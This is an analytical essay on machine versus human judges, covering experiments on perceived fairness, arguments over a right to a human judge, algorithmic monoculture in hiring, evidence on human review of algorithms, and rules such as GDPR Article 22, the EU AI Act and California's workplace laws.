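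Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, point out that human judges decide many cases without a hearing and that a hearing before a machine may cost less. If a tenant would otherwise abandon a claim for her deposit because a lawyer would cost more than she could win, she doesn't lose a human judge when a machine hears her case.

The Nation (2026) is sceptical of promises that AI will close the "justice gap" between rich and poor. One danger is that the rich will keep human judges while everyone else gets software. That would be unequal, though a tenant might reasonably prefer software to no hearing at all.

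The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have any general right to a human judge. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court, for example against a program that discriminates. He also writes, in a passage that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote, that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

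Evidence from bail hearings supports his caution. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports on an American city where, from 2016 to 2020, judges received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial. They could overrule it, and they had information it didn't use, such as details of the current charges and defendants' mental health. Even so, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

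A right to a human judge could therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect. Suppose human judges would needlessly jail 50 of 1,000 defendants and a machine would needlessly jail 30. Giving all 1,000 a human judge would needlessly jail at least 20 people whom the machine would have let go. If the right exists for the defendant's sake, the court could let each defendant give it up, as many courts let defendants give up the right to a lawyer. But if human judges are there so that citizens can govern themselves, a defendant may not be entitled to give up the right.

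### How fair machine judges seem

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether the public sees machine judges as less fair than human judges. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population. Each read one story about a man seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. Either a person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy or impossible to follow. In hearings before an algorithm, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

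On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the person. A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised ratings by 0.30 points. The kind of case mattered much more than any of these. The algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence scored about 4.4, while the human arbitrator who refused him a refund scored 3.6. People may have distrusted the arbitration because the seller's terms required it, though the study didn't test this.

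In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The algorithm's disadvantage was 0.58 points, while a hearing added 0.29 and understandable reasoning added 0.30. An algorithm that offered both was therefore about level with a human judge who offered neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting" and conclude that a machine could make up for any fairness advantage human judges have.

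But the algorithm matches the human judge only if the judge doesn't also hold a hearing or explain the decision. The averages below, calculated from the study's published estimates, compare the two under the same conditions.

| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| With a hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning impossible to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
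| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

Neither improvement narrowed the gap when both judges offered it, and the gap looks slightly wider, though that could be due to chance. So the result is encouraging for people like the tenant, who would otherwise get no hearing, but it gives a court that already holds good hearings no reason to think the public would find a machine equally fair.

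The researchers also asked participants what they believed about each judge and estimated how much of the gap these beliefs explained. The belief that the algorithm was less accurate explained 29 per cent, and the belief that it considered the facts less thoroughly explained 27 per cent. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and doubts about whether he'd had a chance to speak explained 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't check. If they are roughly right, people's objection to machine judges has less to do with Pasquale's concerns than with the quality of the decision. The four beliefs leave nearly a third of the gap unexplained, and part of that could come from a feeling that a person should decide.

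Avery (2025), in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, studied law's "halo", a term he takes from the legal scholar Donald Regan for the respect people feel that law deserves, which is broader than fairness. In one experiment, participants read a court's ruling on the use of a public park. The judge had worked alone, used AI for research, or let AI do the research and write the opinion, which he then approved. The text was the same each time, but participants thought the ruling had less moral authority, and was less able to influence people's moral beliefs, when AI had written it. Using AI only for research lowered their ratings less. An experiment on statutes gave similar results. Avery acknowledges that these studies are few and their samples modest.

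*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges and algorithms with a hybrid procedure in two experiments with 7,651 participants. In the hybrid, a person saw the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. With the hybrid, the gap in perceived fairness with human judges disappeared, even when the person barely reviewed the recommendation. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals.

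The two sets of results may be compatible, since people could think a procedure is perfectly fair and still respect the ruling less. But the 2026 result makes it harder to cite public opinion in support of Avery's driver. Participants were largely content with a person who glanced at the file, whereas the driver was supposed to get a person who listened and weighed her arguments. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look legitimate.

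### From a preference to a right

"Legitimacy" can mean that people accept a court's authority, or that they have good reason to accept it. Surveys measure acceptance. Avery's essay often switches between the two meanings, as when he compares law to an apple. He describes two identical apples, one of which doesn't strike you as food at all, and he thinks you would have to conclude that it wasn't really an apple. But it would still feed you, so you would have more reason to doubt your reaction than to doubt that it was an apple.

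Courts do have a practical reason to care whether the public accepts their rulings. As Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note, people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so a court that nobody respected would struggle to do its work. This may justify keeping human judges for the public's sake. But the driver can't claim that a court wronged her merely because other people would respect its ruling less.

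Machine use can't affect people's acceptance of a judgment if they don't know about it. In 2023 the English appeal judge Sir Colin Birss said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already knew and had put the answer in a judgment. If Avery's participants are typical, some readers now respect that judgment a little less, but only because Birss disclosed what he had done. A court could keep its readers' respect by using machines in secret, but hardly anyone would say that this gave litigants what they were owed.

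A preference can also rest on prejudice or a mistake. If most people a century ago thought women made less fair judges, that didn't give a defendant a right to be tried by a man. The participants who doubted the algorithm's accuracy had read that it was highly accurate, in almost the same words used to describe the human judge. They may have had good reasons not to believe this, but if they are worried about accuracy, better evidence about machines should weaken their preference. The right that Avery and Pasquale have in mind would hold even if everyone knew the machine was more accurate.

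The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when one of their interests is a good enough reason to put other people under a duty. On that account, an argument for a right to a human judge has to show three things.

1. The person judged has an interest that a correct machine ruling doesn't satisfy.
2. Only a human judge can satisfy it.
3. It is important enough to justify what a human judge would cost other people.

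An interest in accuracy fails at once, because the machine's ruling is correct. An interest in receiving reasons fails at the second step if the machine can give its real ones. The interest in being heard by a person gets further. A court could try to satisfy it by having a clerk listen to the driver and pass on what she said to the machine, which would decide. But she might then feel like a customer complaining to a sympathetic receptionist who can't change the bill. If she wants to persuade a person who can cancel the fine, she needs a human judge. This interest runs into difficulty at the third step, because a family facing eviction has to wait while a judge spends an hour on her parking fine.

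The case for a human judge is stronger when a court condemns someone. A court that convicts a man of theft finds that he took the money and also blames him on behalf of the community, and it is doubtful whether a program can blame anybody. If only members of his community may condemn him in its name, he has an interest that a machine can't satisfy, and his liberty and reputation are important enough to justify the cost of a human judge. This argument is close to what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say about juries, but it doesn't require jurors to have any real chance of being tried themselves.

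A defender of machine judgment could suggest that the program decide the facts and a human judge then pronounce the conviction. It seems she would be blaming the defendant, rather than just announcing a result, only if she had considered the evidence herself. If she had to consider it properly, the program would not be replacing her.

Under this argument, defendants in serious criminal cases would have a right to a human judge, but a man seeking a refund for a camera would have little claim to one. There is little sign that the public makes this distinction. In the 2020 experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, the algorithm scored 0.35 points below the human arbitrator in the camera case and 0.56 points below the human judge in the manslaughter case. The difference between those two gaps could easily be due to chance.

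## Who should decide consequential matters

Even if a man seeking a refund for a camera has no right to a human judge, a court might still do better to give him one. Courts, schools and companies can also divide the work between people and machines in four main ways.

1. The machine decides, and its verdict is final.
2. The machine decides, but anyone who objects can appeal to a person.
3. A person decides after seeing the machine's recommendation.
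4. People decide without any recommendation from a machine, because the matter is reserved to them.

### What the choice depends on

A machine can safely make the final decision if people soon discover its mistakes. When a sorting machine misreads a postcode, the letter comes back. But a bank that lets a machine decide on loans finds out which borrowers fail to repay, and doesn't automatically learn which of the people it refused would have repaid. Only those people have a reason to complain, so the bank needs an appeal process to hear about these mistakes.

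An appeal is useful only to the extent that it can correct a mistake. A court can refund a wrongful fine with interest, but no appeal can give someone back a year spent in prison. When a mistake can't be undone, the court has to take care before the verdict takes effect, which is a reason to have a person decide.

People may also disagree about the standard itself. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy in the war crimes experiment, so a court that used it would settle the old argument over whether sympathy should influence judges, in every case at once. Human judges disagree with one another, which gives appeal courts and legislatures something to correct. But once a legislature has settled the standard, that disagreement is no longer a reason against letting a machine apply it.

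Finally, the people being judged may have consented to a machine's decision. Two companies can agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, so they can surely agree to let a program settle it. Their agreement gives the program an authority that accuracy alone could not. But consent has limits. A shopper who clicks "I agree" has hardly chosen who will judge her, and a medical student who accepts machine marking can't accept it on behalf of her future patients.

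### When every judge is the same machine

If a machine is exactly as accurate as one human judge, replacing a single judge with it would not change the error rate, but replacing several judges with it still could.

Suppose good applicants each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the employers judge independently, all five will reject one good applicant in 100,000 (0.1⁵ = 0.00001). If they all use one system that always gives the same applicant the same verdict, all five will reject one in ten. The table shows what happens to 100,000 good applicants.

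| | Five independent judges | One system used five times |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Applicants rejected at least once | about 41,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

Both arrangements make the same number of mistakes, and about 31,000 fewer people are rejected under the shared system. But an applicant needs only one job, so four rejections out of five do her little harm, while a fifth leaves her without one.

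Real employers aren't fully independent, because some good applicants look bad on paper to everyone. Suppose one good applicant in ten has an odd CV that each employer rejects half the time, and each employer rejects the other good applicants just often enough to keep its overall rate at 10 per cent. All five would then reject the same good applicant about once in 320 cases. That is far more often than once in 100,000, but much less often than once in ten.

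In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) ask whether employers benefit from using the same algorithm, and treat the applicant whom every employer rejects as a separate concern. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can use its own judgment or a more accurate shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm and yet hire weaker candidates than if neither had used it.

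| The firm uses | Its rival uses | Chance of a good hire if the firm picks first | If it picks second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the algorithm | the algorithm | 82% | 50% | 66% |
| its own judgment | the algorithm | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| the algorithm | its own judgment | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| its own judgment | its own judgment | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, they average 66 per cent, compared with 67.5 per cent if neither does. When both use it, the firm that picks second has to take the runner-up on the list its rival has just used, whereas its own ranking would have been less accurate but independent. The paradox requires an algorithm that is only somewhat better than people, because a nearly perfect one would put the best two candidates at the top of the list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*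 (2026) sets an upper bound on such losses in a related hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to threaten overall welfare there, but it leaves the question open for other models.

Employers could try to avoid the problem by using different systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such systems differ by comparing the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed among the three wrong options. More accurate models made the same mistakes more often, even when the models came from different companies. The study had no human comparison, and people probably share mistakes too, since some wrong answers are tempting.

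Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of them were no doubt unsuited to the job. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favourites had several offers to choose from, but this didn't help the other applicants. The firms did best with the latest models, which made similar mistakes but fewer of them, so accuracy can matter more than variety.

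In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose which of two applicants to interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten usually preferred the rival. The exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent for the raw models and 17.3 per cent after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Much of this rise seems to come from the models getting better at recognising qualifications. Ten perfect models would exclude about half of all applicants, because only one of each pair can get the interview. More troublingly, when the researchers varied the graduation dates on the same profiles, the post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older versions and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones. An older applicant who faces this bias at one firm is likely to face it at others.

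Shared systems also reward anyone who learns to fool them. Volokh says the main practical worries about AI judges are that people will hack them or exploit unexpected glitches. A lawyer who discovers that a certain phrase sways one human judge can use it only in that judge's courtroom, but a phrase that sways a national program would work in every courtroom. Appealing the program's decision to a second copy of it would be worthless, because the copy would make the same mistake.

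### Whether human review helps

Many governments let a machine recommend a decision as long as a person reviews it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, guidelines and similar documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

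Green argues that policies requiring people to review algorithms' recommendations have two flaws. First, people are bad at reviewing them. Sometimes they defer too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. People also sometimes defer too little, and in the wrong cases. American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Second, requiring review that doesn't work makes a bad algorithm look safe, and when something goes wrong, the official who approved the recommendation gets blamed instead of whoever chose the system.

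*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best evidence on how people and machines perform together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone. This second comparison slightly understates how well the combinations did, because part of the better performer's lead may be luck.

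The average combines very different results. The combination beat both the person and the machine by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the machine alone by 0.54 when the machine was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which people used equally accurate programs for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
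| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to know when to trust themselves. Those who can tell a sparrow from a finch notice when the program confuses them, but people who do little better than chance on hotel reviews have no way of knowing which of the program's answers to change.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier one. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The second figure also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because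 few studies had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and machines handled different parts of a task, though these comparisons can't establish that dividing the work was the cause.

The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its work. Suppose an examiner reviews 1,000 marks given by a machine, correcting 60 per cent of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 5 per cent of the right ones. If the machine made 100 mistakes, she corrects 60 and introduces 45 new ones, which leaves 85. If it made only 30, she corrects 18 and introduces about 48, so she doubles the number of mistakes to about 60, even though she is just as careful.

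Appeals can make the same examiner useful again. Suppose that 15 of the 30 wrong marks are too low, and that 12 of those students appeal along with 50 whose marks were right. She corrects about seven marks and spoils two or three. She does better because the students have picked out cases where a mistake is more likely. Students won't appeal the 15 marks that are too high, so the board would have to look for those itself. Green objects that appeals leave the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not have the knowledge or money to complain. A board could reduce this burden by making appeals free and easy, but some students would still assume that the computer must be right.

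The experiments measure accuracy, but review may have another purpose. If a losing party should have someone who can answer for the verdict, a reviewer might be worth having even if she makes verdicts somewhat less accurate. But then she must reach her own view, which an official with two minutes for each file can't do. An institution could test whether a reviewer reaches her own view by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to her files. It could also ask her to write down her verdict before she sees the machine's.

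Green would move much of the scrutiny to before an algorithm is used. An agency that wanted to use one for important decisions would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval. This is a better way to catch systematic faults, such as a bias against older applicants, which no reviewer could see in a single file. It wouldn't help a student whose essay the program misread, so she would still need an appeal.

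### Four decisions

A practice essay, a final examination, a contract arbitration and a prison sentence differ a good deal in the features that should guide the choice of who decides.

| | Can anyone detect mistakes? | Can they undo them? | Is the standard disputed? | Did the person judged consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice essay | yes, if the teacher looks | yes | a little | usually |
| Final examination | yes, by re-marking | only for a while | somewhat | no |
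| Arbitration between companies | sometimes | mostly, with money | less, since they chose the rules | yes |
| Prison sentence | rarely | no | deeply | no |

A machine can reasonably give the final mark on a practice essay, since a silly mark does little harm and the student can ask her teacher about it. But a program that gives higher marks to long essays could gradually teach a whole class to pad before anybody notices, so the teacher should read some of the essays herself, more to check the program than the marks.

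A wrong mark on a final examination can make a student lose her university place, and she can't choose another examiner. As long as the evidence on machine marking of long essays is mixed, it is safer for people to mark and for the machine to flag marks that look odd. If the evidence improves, machine marking with free appeals would become defensible, provided the board also re-marks a random sample and keeps enough examiners who can tell when the program is wrong.

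Every university a student applies to already relies on the same examination marks. Software would also subject different subjects to the same marking system. If one program marks history, English and psychology, a student whose style it undervalues loses marks in all three, whereas three human examiners would probably judge that style differently.

Arbitration between companies is the most promising place to let a machine really decide. Volokh calls arbitration a "test bench" for AI judges. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper, if both parties agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it and issues the final award. So despite its name, the AI arbitrator only advises the human one, and whether she really decides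 depends on how much time her fee pays for her to spend on the review.

The legal commentator David Lat would go further in small cases. He writes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that he would gladly have argued his own traffic ticket before a "judge-bot" in return for an immediate ruling. He suggests a pilot programme in which both sides consent to an AI judge and can appeal to a human one. The experiment is sensible because the stakes are low and a human judge remains available. But the people who volunteer may be those with simple cases, so good results wouldn't show that an AI judge could handle everyone's.

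Consent to a program's judgment is weaker when one side writes the contract. A shop that sends all its disputes to the same program will have hundreds of chances to learn which arguments work, while a customer with a broken camera has one. Shops can study human arbitrators too, but a program that never changes is easier to study.

A prison sentence has none of the features that favour a machine. Nobody can check afterwards whether it was right or give back the time served, people disagree about what punishment is for, and the defendant didn't consent. Even if judges did worse than an algorithm at bail hearings, that wouldn't be enough reason to stop trusting them with sentences. Bail depends largely on a prediction, such as whether the defendant will come back for trial, which a court can check for the people it releases. Sentencing also requires judging how much blame someone deserves, which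 isn't a prediction.

Green describes two rulings, in Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016, in which state supreme courts allowed the use of algorithmic risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. His evidence suggests that this freedom protects defendants less than the courts assumed. A court worried about arbitrary sentences could instead ask the judge to write down a provisional sentence and only then show her what other judges have given in similar cases. She would learn whether her sentence was unusually harsh without having started from anyone else's number.

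### The rules as they stand

Laws and official rules mostly concern the authority claim, because they settle who may make the binding decision. They usually don't forbid machines from doing the work, and they hardly ever depend on whether a machine's judgment is the same kind of thing as a person's.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Accuracy is not an exception, so even if a program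 assesses loans as well as a bank's best clerk, the bank still needs one of these three to let the program decide alone.

The main court ruling on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself was a decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this depended on the factual finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court was also worried that people might lose their right to information about how an automated decision works if nobody counted as having made one.

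Volokh would let a program serve as a judge once human judges almost never changed its drafts. The court in effect says that such a program is already acting as the judge. But people may almost always agree with a program whether or not they check its work. If a program is right 97 per cent of the time, a careful clerk will confirm about 97 per cent of its recommendations, and a lazy one will confirm all of them. To tell them apart, we'd have to see what they do with the 3 per cent that are wrong.

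In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people are entitled to know, in a case where a phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract because of her credit score. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025* reports that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way the person can understand. A complicated formula isn't enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may help. Volokh's persuasive opinion would not meet this requirement, because it needn't reflect how the program reached its verdict.

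The EU's AI Act classifies software that grades students or helps judges apply the law as high-risk. Its makers must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act doesn't forbid schools to let software determine marks. Its preamble is stricter about courts and says that AI may support judges but humans must still make the final decision. The duties for high-risk software were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

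When the pandemic cancelled examinations in England in 2020, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, based partly on each school's past results. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades, students protested, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades. In 2024 Ofqual said that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its rules, because marking requires human judgment and because AI might be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. Better software could fix the problems in the second reason, but the requirement for human judgment would remain. That requirement comes closer than any other rule here to rejecting the claim that equal performance makes human and machine judgment the same. Since Ofqual objects to AI as the *sole* marker, exam boards may still be able to use it to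 check human markers.

California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that from July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely on it "primarily", a term the Act leaves undefined, a person must corroborate the decision, and if that reviewer can't, the employer may not use the system's output. Corroboration requires more than a signature, but the reviewer may use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse program recommends firing a worker for scanning too few parcels, when his scanner was broken. A reviewer who checks only the scan counts will confirm the decision, but one who asks his supervisor will learn about the scanner and reject it.

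According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, another California law signed that day bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Taken literally, the law would apply even to a program that diagnosed better than the doctor, so it conflicts with both the substitution claim and the authority claim.

| Rule | Can a machine do the work? (substitution claim) | Can its verdict bind? (authority claim) |
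|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | yes | only through contract, consent or law |
| EU AI Act, grading | yes, with human oversight | the Act doesn't rule it out |
| EU AI Act, courts | only as an assistant | no, according to the preamble |
| Ofqual | in part | not as the sole marker |
| California, dismissals | yes, as a basis for the decision | no |
| California, clinics | only as an adviser | no |
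| American Arbitration Association | yes, if both parties agree | no, a human arbitrator issues the award |

These rules mostly regulate one decision-maker at a time, so they do little about mistakes that many decision-makers share. The SCHUFA ruling is a partial exception, because it reaches an agency whose scores many lenders use. The danger is best documented in hiring, and National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that a broader Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring. The law that passed provides a human reviewer for a worker whom a program recommends dismissing, but not for an applicant whom the same program has rejected at ten firms. Each firm could pass an audit of its own system without anyone noticing that all ten had rejected her. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators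 to measure how closely different firms' biases match. A regulator could do this by sending the same invented applications to every firm and counting the applicants whom none of them would interview.
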